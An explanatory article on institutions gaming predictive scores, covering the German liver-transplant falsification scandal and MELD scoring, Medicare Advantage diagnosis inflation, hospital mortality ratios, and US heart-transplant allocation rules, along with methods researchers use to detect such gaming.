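# Gaming of predictive scores by the institutions they are used to govern

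## What it means to govern an institution by a predictive score

A predictive score is a number computed from recorded data to estimate a future outcome, such as a patient's death within three months or the cost of a person's medical care next year. Regulators and public payers use such scores to decide which patients receive donor organs, which hospitals pay penalties and how much money health insurers get. The hospital or insurer affected by the score usually supplies the data used to compute it. It can therefore obtain a more favorable score without performing any better, which is usually called gaming.

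In 2010 and 2011, a transplant surgeon in Göttingen, Germany, arranged for false reports that six patients with failing livers had undergone dialysis, the mechanical cleaning of the blood when the kidneys fail. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2017) explained why these reports moved the patients up the waiting list. The list ranks most patients by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which combines three blood values. One is creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. If a patient has had two dialysis sessions in the week before the test, the score uses the maximum creatinine value of 4.0 mg/dl, whatever the laboratory measured. In a worked example from *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Otto, 2013), a patient with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dl scores 23 without dialysis and 34 with it.

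Every system of this kind has the same parts. The regulator cares about an outcome, which in liver allocation is death while waiting for a transplant. A model predicts that outcome. A MELD score of 6 corresponds to a 1% chance of dying within three months, and a score of 40 to a 98% chance. The governed institution sends in the inputs, which are the recorded facts from which the model computes the score. Something of value, here a liver, depends on the result. Under its standard procedure, Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in eight European countries, must offer livers strictly in order of score, even if everyone knew that a patient lower down needed the organ more urgently. This rule takes away doctors' discretion at the moment of allocation, but they still control the data they send in.

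Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare enrollees, has the same structure, with money in place of organs. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government predicts each enrollee's medical costs from age, sex and recorded diagnoses, and pays the insurer more for people who look sicker. The government fits the model on people in Traditional Medicare, which it runs itself and where, according to the paper, there is no incentive to misreport diagnoses. It then applies the model to private insurers, which do have that incentive.

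### Two uses of a score

MELD ranks individual patients for transplant, and the Medicare formula sets the payment for each enrollee. A higher predicted risk brings an earlier organ or a larger payment.

A regulator can also use predictions to judge the institution itself. Judging hospitals by raw death counts would penalize those that take the sickest patients, so the regulator compares each hospital's deaths with the number a model predicts for patients like its own. Statisticians call this risk adjustment. *Hospital implementation of health information technology and quality of care*, a study of 401 American hospitals, used the usual method. It estimated each patient's risk of death based on the diagnosis and its severity, added up the risks to get the expected number of deaths, and divided the observed deaths by that number. A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected.

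The expected number of deaths is only as accurate as the records used to calculate it. *Impact of ASA score misclassification on NSQIP predicted mortality* describes a hospital that had 33 surgical deaths in 2014 against 30.6 expected, a ratio of 1.08. The hospital's researchers found errors in the grades for how ill each patient was before the operation, and on balance the grades were too low. Correcting them raised the expected number to about 33.5 and lowered the ratio to 0.99. The hospital went from worse than expected to slightly better, although neither its care nor the number of deaths had changed.

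That hospital was correcting a mistake, but the arithmetic would be the same for a hospital that exaggerated. The same exaggeration therefore helps an institution under both uses of a score. It raises priority or payment for the single case, and it raises the number of deaths the institution may have before anyone complains. A single false entry can even have both effects. According to Otto's slides, one-year survival after liver transplantation in the Eurotransplant area in 2007 and 2008 was about 81% for patients with MELD scores of 20 to 24, and 59% for scores of 30 to 34. A patient with a true score of 23 and a reported score of 34 would get a liver sooner and, other things equal, have the survival odds of the healthier group. If a regulator computed the centre's expected survival from reported scores, the centre would appear to have done unusually well.

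### Three kinds of gaming, and what is not gaming

Gaming means changing a score without a matching change in what the score is meant to predict or measure. The word does not imply that anyone broke a rule.

The plainest kind of gaming is to record something untrue, as when a car dealer winds back an odometer. The Göttingen dialysis reports are an example of this kind, called falsification.

Score-driven treatment is real treatment that a patient receives only because the score counts it. Similarly, some people take out loans they don't need because lenders' formulas reward a history of repayment, but repaying those loans makes them no more reliable. Score-driven treatment can be worse for the patient than a false record of treatment, because an unneeded procedure carries its own risks.

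Selection means choosing which cases enter or leave the measured group. A school that talks its weaker pupils out of sitting an exam raises its average without improving its teaching. Some evidence suggests that the choice of cases can matter more than how they are described. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' administrative codes with patients' charts. The codes missed many risk factors. Even so, when the sepsis cases came from the charts and only the risk factors came from the codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the chart-based rates. When the codes determined which patients had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09, or almost none. The study examined inaccurate coding, not gaming, but it suggests that a hospital trying to game its death rate would get the most for its effort by changing which patients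 are counted as having sepsis.

Scores also move because institutions get better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response to a rule gaming if it changes only the score, and improvement if it also changes the outcome. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only leads them to pad their applications if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. Applicants behave identically in both cases, so the company cannot tell which case it is in without knowing whether contributing improves programming skill.

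More complete record-keeping is hard to place in this division. A hospital that starts recording its patients' diabetes changes its expected deaths without making anyone healthier, so under a strict reading of the test this is gaming, even though the new score is more accurate. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes two English hospitals whose depth of coding, roughly the number of diagnoses that staff note for each admission, rose at one site and fell at the other. Expected deaths fell at the second site, which the researchers attributed to the thinner coding rather than to healthier patients. American insurers defend themselves with a related argument, reported by Zapzalka and colleagues, that screening and home visits find illnesses that Traditional Medicare overlooks. This may well be partly true. But insurers could also look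 hardest for the illnesses that increase their payments. Every entry would then be accurate and the payment still too high, because the government fitted its formula to people whose doctors had not looked so hard.

Honest mistakes can also look like gaming. After the transplant scandal, the university hospital in Leipzig had its laboratory check every MELD request, and Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 7,270 of them in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*. In 30 cases clinicians had wrongly claimed qualifying dialysis, and correcting the claim lowered the median score from 33.0 to 22.5. In only four cases had they wrongly denied it. The laboratory found no deliberate misreporting, and careless errors would also produce more false claims than false denials, because patients without dialysis outnumbered those with it by about twelve to one.

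### Goodhart's law and what it leaves out

The standard reference on this subject is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in the proceedings of a conference held in Sydney that July. Goodhart told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that the remark had been "a throwaway line in a speech". Others later came up with the better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

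An explainer from Lancaster University illustrates the original version of Goodhart's law with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales and population growth rise and fall together, and a government tries to slow population growth by restricting ring sales. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the old relationship between ring sales and births will disappear. Nobody in this example cheats, but the law still applies because it covers any regularity that breaks down when used for control. Gaming is one way this can happen.

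Goodhart's law about measures and targets is true but not very informative for a regulator, because it can't be used to predict who will game a score, how much, or who will get hurt. All 24 German liver transplant centres used the same score under the same organ shortage, so the law gives the same prediction for each of them. Yet auditors found no sign of systematic or deliberate falsification at 20 of the centres, according to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2013*, the annual report of Saxony's medical chamber (the Sächsische Landesärztekammer). Otto's table of the audit lists guideline breaches of all kinds in 79 of the 105 cases checked in Göttingen and in none of the 30 checked in Hannover.

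The amount of gaming matters because a payer can tolerate some of it. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) cites an estimate by the economists Geruso and Layton that payment by diagnosis raises reported risk scores in Medicare Advantage by 6 to 16% with no matching change in illness. If every insurer inflated its scores by the same percentage, the government could reduce them all to match, but a uniform reduction is unfair when some insurers inflate far more than others. Who is harmed depends on the kind of gaming. A false dialysis report hurts the patient who would otherwise have received the liver, an unneeded procedure hurts the patient who undergoes it, and an invented diagnosis costs taxpayers money. The damage can also spread beyond the cases involved. Organ donation in Germany fell by 16.3% in 2013, and the Saxon chamber blamed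 the scandal without hesitation, though a fall in a single year is weak evidence of its cause.

### How researchers detect gaming

An entry in a medical record may be accurate, mistaken or deliberately false, and institutions that game their scores seldom admit it. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the records that illness alone would not produce.

A shift in medical practice after a rule change can be evidence of gaming. In 2018 the United States revised its waiting list for heart transplants. The new rules put patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that sits in the aorta and assists the heart, in the second-highest of six tiers, and patients with a durable implanted pump in the fourth. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites data in which the share of patients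 bridged to transplant with a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Heart disease itself is unlikely to have changed that much in the year of a new policy. But the increase does not show which patients did not need the pump, and the paper allows that some of the change may have had legitimate medical reasons.

Another approach is to compare institutions that compete with institutions that do not. If treatment depends only on illness, similar patients should get similar treatment whether their hospital shares a waiting list with rivals or is the only one in its region. If a treatment that raises priority is more common where hospitals compete for the same organs, that suggests gaming. The comparison is imperfect because isolated hospitals may also have motives to game, since a surgeon with no local rival can still want to do many operations. A German transplant surgeon told Rehsmann (2023),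 in *A revealing scandal*, that colleagues across the country always asked how many operations a clinic had done and never how many patients had survived.

Comparisons between institutions must also account for how sick their patients are. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two insurers. At the first, 5% of enrollees have some condition and the insurer reports 10%. At the second, 12% have it and the insurer reports about 14%. Reported rates alone would make the second insurer look more suspect, although the first has invented half the cases it reports. Outsiders don't know the true rates, so they can't calculate the amount of gaming from the data. The paper proves that they can still rank insurers by willingness to game, by estimating how often each would have recorded the condition in the same group of people. A higher estimate indicates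 more willingness. The proof assumes that the background facts about patients are true and complete enough to make the groups comparable, and that all insurers face the same payments and the same basic costs of manipulation.

The most persuasive evidence tends to come from data that nobody gains by changing. New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted* reports that investigators in Göttingen noticed normal urea levels in many patients with supposed kidney trouble. Urea rises when kidneys fail, but it is not part of the MELD score, so nobody had falsified it. In Leipzig, investigators compared the transplant lists with the patients' records, and The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records* reports that only 17 of 54 patients listed with kidney failure were on dialysis.

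Zapzalka and colleagues turn the same idea into a measurement. A real disease has consequences, and a disease that exists only on paper has none. Suppose that in Traditional Medicare a certain condition raises the chance of dying within the year by 20 percentage points, among otherwise similar people. Suppose that among one insurer's enrollees, those with the condition on record die only 15 points more often than those without it. If the condition is equally dangerous for everyone who has it, the missing 5 points imply that a quarter of the insurer's records are false:

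misreporting rate = (true effect − apparent effect) / true effect = (20 − 15) / 20 = 25%

They applied a fuller version of this to people who had just switched from Traditional Medicare to a private insurer, so that the previous year's diagnoses came from a time when no insurer had a reason to inflate them. As a check, they included diagnoses that do not affect payment. The estimated rate of false records was statistically indistinguishable from zero for those diagnoses and well above zero for the two paid diagnoses they tested. When they looked at five insurers separately on one paid diagnosis, two stood out.

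The method assumes that a condition is as deadly under private insurance as under Traditional Medicare, and insurers object to this assumption. If an insurer kept its patients alive longer, or found the disease earlier and in milder forms, the measured effect on deaths would shrink and the formula would wrongly count the difference as false reporting. The result for diagnoses that bring no extra payment counts against that explanation, because better care should show up there too, unless insurers improved care only where they were paid for the diagnosis. The method also can't detect treatment chosen for its effect on the score, such as inserting a balloon pump, because the treatment took place and the record of it is accurate.

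Such comparisons can also clear an institution of gaming. English hospital trusts receive an alert when their death rate for a condition looks too high, and most of the trusts studied in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* changed some of their data after an alert. These changes don't appear to explain the later fall in death rates, because on average they raised the trusts' relative risk of death by 1 to 5%. The crude death rate, which doesn't adjust for how ill the patients were, also fell.

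## Liver transplants: intensive-care beds, blood values and false dialysis records

Before March 2002, American patients waiting for a liver in an intensive care unit ranked ahead of everyone on the local waiting list who was outside intensive care. Hospitals normally reserve intensive care for people in grave danger, so it seemed a fair sign of urgency. But the hospital that assigned the beds also ran the transplant centre, so it could move its own patients up the list by admitting them to intensive care.

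*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) describes other weaknesses of the old list. Doctors sorted patients into a few broad grades of illness, so many patients tied. Time on the list broke the ties, so a centre could gain by listing people years before they needed a liver. The grade depended partly on ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and its severity was a matter of opinion without invasive surgery. Being in intensive care helped a patient more than an early listing or a generous assessment of ascites, because it put the patient ahead of people who had waited longer.

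The best-known case came from Chicago, where several centres competed for the same livers. According to press reports that Snyder quotes, some of the intensive-care patients at the University of Illinois Medical Center spent their weekends at home. One played a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. Authorities alleged that one patient on the list did not qualify for a transplant. Medicare fined the university $2 million. The case combines score-driven treatment, where patients occupy intensive-care beds they don't need, with false records that place patients in intensive care when they are elsewhere.

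### When the beds stopped counting

A scandal at one hospital doesn't show how common the practice was. Snyder could study the whole country because the rule changed on a single day. On 1 March 2002, the United States stopped counting intensive care when ranking patients for liver transplants and began using blood tests instead. He compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after.

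He also compared the 23 local areas that had one transplant centre with the 27 that had between two and six. Centres in the area where a liver was donated had first claim on it, and about 74% of livers stayed in their area. When a centre without local rivals moved a patient up the list, that patient mostly overtook the centre's other patients. If gaming was common, intensive-care use should therefore have fallen most in the areas with several centres.

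Across the country, the share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. The recipients were not getting healthier. Their average MELD score rose from 18.3 to 20.0. Snyder's figures for the two kinds of area are:

| | Year before reform | Year after reform |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, one centre in area | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, several centres in area | 26.8% | 14.1% |
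| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

After the reform, intensive-care use fell by almost 13 percentage points in areas with several centres and by little more than 3 in areas with one. Before the reform, intensive-care recipients in areas with several centres were about three points healthier than those elsewhere. That gap then disappeared, as one would expect if the competing centres had stopped admitting patients who didn't need intensive care.

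The fall in intensive care persisted when Snyder controlled for other differences between areas, such as the shortage of livers, the number of transplants, the prestige of the hospitals and each area's own trend over time. Each additional centre was associated with a further drop of 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points. The change in how ill the intensive-care patients were is less certain, and in one of the more demanding versions of the analysis it could have been chance. Because poor-quality organs often go to very sick patients, Snyder also checked whether competitive areas had become choosier about livers. Using donor age as a proxy for quality, he found no sign that they had. Still, he does not claim that competition caused the gaming, because cities with five transplant centres differ in many ways from places with one, and he had no experiment that varied the number of centres.

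Snyder's finding about the livers themselves is more surprising. Suppose two centres share a list and each puts its sickest patients into intensive care. Both groups move up the list, and the order between them stays much the same. Abolishing the rule would then reduce the use of intensive-care beds without changing who gets a liver. If healthier patients had been overtaking sicker ones, the average recipient in competitive areas should have become noticeably sicker after the reform, compared with recipients elsewhere.

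That did not happen. The estimated effect of an additional centre was close to zero. The upper end of its margin of error was 0.66 MELD points, which Snyder equates to about 0.3% in expected one-year survival. He concludes that the competing centres mostly used the beds to keep their sickest patients near the top of the waiting list, and that their efforts largely cancelled out. The practice still wasted intensive care on patients who did not need it. No centre could easily stop alone, because its patients would have fallen behind those of its rivals.

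This finding deserves weight because people can easily assume that gaming a waiting list must kill patients further down. A possible bias in the data would also have worked against the finding. Snyder measured illness using blood values, which centres had a new motive to inflate after March 2002. If competitive centres had done so, their recipients would have looked sicker after the reform, and the old gaming would have seemed more harmful than it was. However, the finding is an average, so it could hide a few livers that went to the wrong people, with grave consequences for the patients who missed out.

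### How the MELD score works

The new American list used the score that Germany later adopted. Its original formula is:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood. INR (international normalized ratio) rises as blood takes longer to clot, which happens when the liver makes too few clotting proteins. Laboratories measure bilirubin and creatinine, the kidney marker, in milligrams per decilitre. Because the formula uses natural logarithms (ln), doubling bilirubin always adds about 2.6 points, doubling INR about 7.8 and doubling creatinine about 6.6. Values below 1 count as 1, so the lowest possible score is 6. Creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0.

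Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a fairly normal reading just after treatment. The score therefore uses a creatinine value of 4.0 for anyone who has had two recent sessions or, as Hunold and colleagues explain, 24 hours of continuous dialysis. This makes medical sense, but it replaces a measurement with the hospital's yes-or-no report of whether the patient had enough dialysis to qualify.

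A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0 has a score of about 15 points. The bilirubin term is 4.15, the INR term is 4.54, the creatinine term is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and the constant is 6.43. If someone falsely reports dialysis, the creatinine term becomes 9.57 × ln(4), or 13.3, and the score rises to about 28 points.

Getting the same 13 points by other means would be much harder. Bilirubin would have to rise to about 100, more than thirty times its true value, or INR from 1.5 to about 4.9. The false dialysis entry also adds the most points for patients with the healthiest kidneys, since a patient whose creatinine is already at 4.0 gains nothing from it. Normal urea readings were therefore a strong sign of manipulation, and they gave investigators in Göttingen their clue.

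Honest measurements can also differ between laboratories. According to the BGH, experts in the Göttingen trial said that differences in INR results change a score by three to five points on average, and by as many as twelve. Blood values are more objective than a doctor's choice of bed, but a patient's place on the list could still depend on the laboratory. The experts also said that the score disadvantages women and bedridden patients, because people with less muscle produce less creatinine.

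### What German doctors falsified

Germany adopted MELD on 16 December 2006, according to *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List* (Ritschl, Wiering and colleagues, 2020). The manipulation became public in 2012. Rehsmann writes that an anonymous caller had told the German Organ Transplantation Foundation, which coordinates donation, about the practices in Göttingen. In *The Silence of Organizations* (2021), Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, recalls rumours of manipulation at the German transplant society's annual meetings a year or two earlier.

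Müller (2012), in *Organ donations*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says that the surgeon at the centre of the case was alleged to have falsified data on more than 20 patients at his previous hospital, in Regensburg, between 2004 and 2006. Prosecutors looked into the matter at the time and decided that it amounted to an administrative offence at most. The hospital tightened its guidelines, and in 2008 the surgeon moved to Göttingen.

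Besides false dialysis reports, Otto, a transplant surgeon in Mainz, listed several other methods in his slides on the audit. Staff added urine to blood samples, which raises creatinine because urine contains a lot of it. They put extra citrate into the sample tubes, which slows clotting and so raises INR. They sent in another patient's blood, or combined readings from different days. They also gave patients the blood thinner Marcumar, which raises INR by slowing clotting in the patient's body. This is a medical risk because people with failing livers already bleed easily.

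Liver cancer offered another way to move patients up the list. A patient with an early tumour may have a nearly normal MELD score and still need a transplant soon, so the rules give such patients a higher, adjusted score. To qualify, a patient needs one tumour between 2 and 5 centimetres across, or up to three tumours smaller than 3 centimetres. Otto reports false statements about the number and size of tumours.

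In Leipzig, manipulated data moved 38 patients up the list between 2010 and 2012, and prosecutors opened an investigation of two senior doctors, according to Stafford, in *German transplant group fights to regain public trust*, a 2013 report in the BMJ. Auditors then examined all 24 German liver programmes, concentrating on transplants from 2010 and 2011. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by a German bioethics reference centre, reports the result. The auditors found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatements at four programmes: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich. Otto's table gives the number of patients whose cases involved any breach of the guidelines, including some from outside those two years:

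| Programme | Patients checked | Patients with a breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 | 75% |
| Münster | 67 | 26 | 39% |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 | 29% |
| Munich, Rechts der Isar | 135 | 38 | 28% |
| The other 20 programmes together | 610 | 77 | 13% |

These shares do not measure how often anyone falsified a score. Rehsmann says that 75% of the Göttingen cases involved falsified records, but Otto's count, which gives the same percentage, covers every kind of breach. For example, some patients with alcohol-related liver disease joined the list before they had gone six months without drinking. That broke a listing rule but did not change anyone's MELD score, so it was not gaming in the sense used here. The auditors also looked specifically for sudden jumps in scores and for reports of dialysis, so the cases they checked may not be typical.

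Still, differences in bookkeeping are unlikely to explain so large a gap between Göttingen and the other programmes. The gap also makes it harder to blame competition alone. In the United States, Snyder found more gaming where more centres shared a list, but German centres all drew on the same international system, and most apparently did not cheat. Rehsmann cites sociologists who found that the manipulating clinics were already well regarded and were not struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants. At the clinic she studied, liver transplants rose from 47 to 85 a year after management pushed for growth and hired new surgeons.

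The difference between the countries also affects who was harmed. Many American centres gamed the system, so their gaming could cancel out. If only four of 24 programmes falsify records, much less of it cancels out, and the patients of the honest programmes fall behind. Nobody has shown how many of them died as a result. A false report did not always change who received a liver. Between October 2008 and October 2011, about 35% of German livers went through an accelerated procedure, used after centres had turned an organ down, in which the accepting centre chose the patient itself.

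### The fall in donations

Stafford reported that Germany had 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011 and 1,046 in 2012. In the first quarter of 2013 there were 230, 18% fewer than in the first quarter of 2012, before the scandal broke. Officials at the German Organ Transplantation Foundation mainly blamed the fraud cases for the decline.

The foundation was not a neutral judge, because in 2011 an anonymous email, apparently from one of its employees, had told politicians that its own poor management was keeping donations low. Ritschl and colleagues also date the start of the decline to before the scandal, which broke in the summer of 2012. Germany had 15.5 deceased donors per million inhabitants in 2010, and the rate then fell steadily to 9.3 in 2017. The sharp drop in the months after the news broke suggests that the scandal made the decline worse, though it is hard to say how much, and a decline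 that lasted until 2017 probably had other causes too.

### Why the courts acquitted the Göttingen surgeon

Prosecutors charged the surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of causing bodily harm resulting in death. They asked for eight years in prison. The regional court in Göttingen acquitted him on all counts in May 2015, though DRZE notes that the court openly disapproved of his conduct. Prosecutors appealed eight of the acquittals, and the BGH upheld all eight in June 2017.

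In six of the eight cases, the court accepted that the surgeon had arranged for false dialysis reports, but those reports were difficult to connect to an attempt to kill. Under German law, a person attempts manslaughter only if he foresees that someone may die and accepts it. A patient who died after being overtaken on the waiting list would have died of liver disease, so the question was whether that patient would almost certainly have survived, or lived longer, with the liver that went to someone else. The surgeon would have had to foresee and accept this.

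The regional court believed that the surgeon had not accepted that overtaken patients might be harmed. Patients near the top of the list generally received more offers than they could use, and he said he had trusted that the first patient overtaken would soon get another suitable liver. He could not have foreseen the outcome for patients further down, because it depended so much on later donors and other centres' decisions. The BGH considered this a defensible reading of the evidence. It added that false reports did not necessarily put a less urgent patient ahead of a more urgent one, since the MELD score measures urgency imperfectly. The surgeon's own patients were in danger of dying soon. The regional court found no sign that he had taken improper payments, and it did not find that he had acted mainly to boost his reputation.

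The other two cases concerned the alcohol rule. Both patients were women with alcohol-related cirrhosis who had not yet gone six months without drinking, and both would have died within days without a transplant. Experts testified that even if half of such patients started drinking again, only about 4% would lose the new liver because of it. The BGH concluded that a strict six-month wait had no medical justification and went beyond the German Medical Association's authority, which was to set down the state of medical knowledge. Breaking the rule therefore could not make the surgeon guilty of attempted manslaughter.

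Parliament had meanwhile made it a separate offence to falsely record or report a patient's condition in order to favour that patient on the waiting list. Since 2013, the offence has carried a sentence of up to two years in prison, according to the Bundesärztekammer (2017), the German Medical Association. The BGH saw the new law as a further sign that the earlier conduct had not been attempted manslaughter, because there would otherwise have been little reason to create an offence with a much lighter sentence.

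### The accused and the disputed rules

Some of the people who came under suspicion had not manipulated anything. The director of the transplant clinic that Rehsmann studied lost his position during the investigation, and the clinic reinstated him after the investigators cleared him. In Göttingen, someone had reported untrue dialysis sessions for one of the two women with cirrhosis and a wrong bilirubin value for the other. The court could not establish that the surgeon had ordered or approved either entry, and many people in a large hospital could have made them.

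The allocation rules were also open to serious criticism, because offering livers to the sickest patients first can mean transplanting people who are too ill to benefit much, especially in a country with few donors. Ritschl and colleagues studied 861 transplants at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Between 2005 and 2012, the average MELD score at transplantation rose from 15.8 to 20.1, and five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3%. Across Germany, they saw no evidence that MELD had lastingly reduced deaths on the waiting list. Falsified scores probably don't explain the changes at the Charité, because the auditors found no breaches in the 19 cases they checked there. But the researchers studied one hospital while donors were becoming scarcer, so they could not isolate the effect of the new rule.

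Otto puts the word "excuse", in quotation marks, above the complaint that German centres were transplanting patients who were too ill. He is right to be sceptical. If MELD favours people who are unlikely to survive, false dialysis reports don't correct that, because they favour whichever patients have a doctor willing to lie. By contrast, the German authorities later accepted much of the criticism of the alcohol rule, and centres have been able to apply for exceptions since 2015.

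### Team decisions, laboratory checks and audits

Until the scandal, a single doctor could decide to put a patient on the waiting list. The new rules gave this decision to a committee that includes doctors who are not treating the patient. Hannover's medical school said in a statement carried by the news service idw that at least three of its doctors had always been involved in each transplant. Hannover's clean audit is consistent with the idea that involving several doctors helps, but a single hospital is weak evidence for it.

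Günter Kirste, then the medical director of the Organ Transplantation Foundation, doubted that a second signature would help because, he told Müller, at least two people must already have been involved in Göttingen. He wanted approval from a specialist outside transplant medicine. Zeier's account of the hospitals supports him. Staff tended to follow the head of their department over the official guidelines, and those who noticed something wrong had no safe way to report it. Committee members who all depend on the same boss may therefore approve whatever that person has signed. Zeier still wants doctors, nurses and coordinators to share in listing decisions, and he credits regular certification by outside consultants with a significant improvement. He adds that treating doctors no longer have access to the Eurotransplant database. In most centres, transplant coordinators now enter the data.

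In their laboratory checks in Leipzig, Hunold and colleagues corrected the mistaken dialysis entries and also withheld 145 scores, or 2% of the total, mostly because of ordinary problems such as missing tubes or blood samples from the wrong patient. Blood thinners had distorted the INR in 24 cases. Clinicians had already declared the drug in 17 of them, and the laboratory discovered most of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that they could miss a blood thinner that changed the INR only slightly.

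A laboratory's choice of machine setting could affect who was offered a liver, even when no one cheated. In a few patients, blood did not clot within the machine's 315-second limit. Their INR then depended on that limit, which each laboratory sets for itself, and a longer limit gave a higher score. Eurotransplant's advisers accepted only the last INR that the laboratory had been able to determine, which gave these patients a lower score. Many of them died within days.

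Audits no longer depend on a tip-off, and every German centre can expect a visit at least once every three years. In the first full round, auditors examined 4,308 patient files from 2010 to 2012, covering transplants of all organs, according to the Bundesärztekammer's *Bericht 2014/2015* (2015). By 2018 the chairman of one of the audit commissions described a genuine change in structure and culture, in a statement accompanying the Bundesärztekammer's *Jahresbericht 2017/2018 der Prüfungskommission und der Überwachungskommission* (2018). He may be right, but he was describing the success of his own inspectors. The audits also come years after the transplants. The Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* covers 58 completed audits, mainly of transplants performed between 2019 and 2021. Half of them were done in writing, without a visit.

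### What the move to blood values changed

Doctors can choose treatment with the score in mind and still report everything accurately, so neither a laboratory check nor the new criminal offence can stop them. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that it may be in a patient's interest to leave failing kidneys untreated for a while, because poor kidney function greatly improves the chance of a transplant. Doctors also plan cancer treatment so that tumours stay within the permitted number and size. Rehsmann considers such tinkering a normal part of transplant medicine, and the doctors she interviewed were uneasy about where the ethical line lay. The problem is much larger in heart transplantation, where the choice of treatment itself sets a patient's priority.

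Using blood values did close off the easiest way to move a patient up the list. Under the old American rule, a doctor could defend almost any intensive-care admission as caution, and centres across the country seem to have taken advantage of it. Whether a dialysis session took place is a matter of fact, which probably deterred many doctors who would have been comfortable using beds generously. But the evidence for a shift from one kind of gaming to another comes from two different countries, and the Regensburg allegations concern the years just before Germany adopted MELD, so the new score cannot have been the only reason that doctors falsified records. It did remove the excuse of medical judgement. To move a patient up by changing a blood value, staff at the four German centres had to tamper with the blood, give a drug the patient did not need, or report a treatment that nobody had given.

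## Heart transplants: when treatment decides priority

The United States ranks heart-transplant candidates mainly by the treatment they are receiving, rather than by a score like MELD. This assumes that doctors reserve the most drastic treatments for the patients closest to death. Doctors therefore set a patient's place in the queue when they choose a treatment, much as American liver centres could before 2002 by assigning intensive-care beds.

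For nearly two decades before October 2018, each adult on the heart transplant waiting list had one of three statuses: 1A for the most urgent, then 1B and 2. High doses of inotropes, drugs that make the heart contract more strongly, or an intra-aortic balloon pump could put a patient in status 1A. James and Smith (2024) report in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* that the number of 1A candidates grew fivefold between 2006 and 2015, and that by 2014 they received more than half of all adult heart transplants. Risk varied widely within 1A, with waiting-list mortality of 4.8% for candidates with an infected implanted pump and 35.7% for those on ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs outside the body.

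### Intensive treatment for patients who were not in shock

In 2018 the physician William Parker and colleagues published a study of candidates whose treatment seemed out of proportion to their illness. The American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Variation in Treatment of Heart Transplant Candidates* (2018) summarises it. The researchers studied 12,762 adults, listed at 108 centres between 2010 and 2015, who did not meet the American Heart Association's criteria for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. They counted the use of high-dose inotropes or a balloon pump in these patients as potential overtreatment.

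They found it in 11.6% of the patients. The rate was 2.1% in the quarter of centres that did it least and 27.6% in the quarter that did it most. The odds were 50% higher at centres that competed locally with two or more others, though the range of uncertainty is 7% to 111%. New York, Chicago and Los Angeles all had high rates.

Some of these patients probably did need the treatment. A patient who is not technically in shock may still be extremely frail, have organs at risk of failing, or be unable to have a durable implanted pump. But if such patients explained the differences between centres, adjusting for patients' characteristics should have narrowed the gap. Two different adjustments left the gap about the same.

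Patients at the aggressive centres had shorter waits and better survival. Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*, a news report on the research, gives a median wait of 146 days at the centres with the highest rates of aggressive treatment and 412 days at those with the lowest. A doctor who refused to escalate treatment would have kept a patient waiting while other doctors' patients moved ahead.

### The six statuses of 2018

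On 18 October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American allocation rules, replaced the three statuses with six. The main ways to qualify are:

| Status | Typical grounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO; surgically implanted pumps for both sides of the heart that tie the patient to the hospital; an implanted pump with life-threatening heart rhythms |
| 2 | Balloon pump; a pump threaded into the heart through an artery, such as the Impella; total artificial heart; a failing durable pump |
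| 3 | High-dose or multiple inotropes with monitoring; other complications of a durable pump; 30 days that doctors may use at their discretion for a patient with a durable pump |
| 4 | Stable on a durable pump; certain conditions, such as congenital heart disease |
| 5 | Waiting for more than one organ |
| 6 | Remaining active candidates |

Statuses 1 and 2 also became more valuable because patients in them have an early claim on hearts from up to 500 nautical miles away, while status 3 patients are first considered for hearts within 250 nautical miles.

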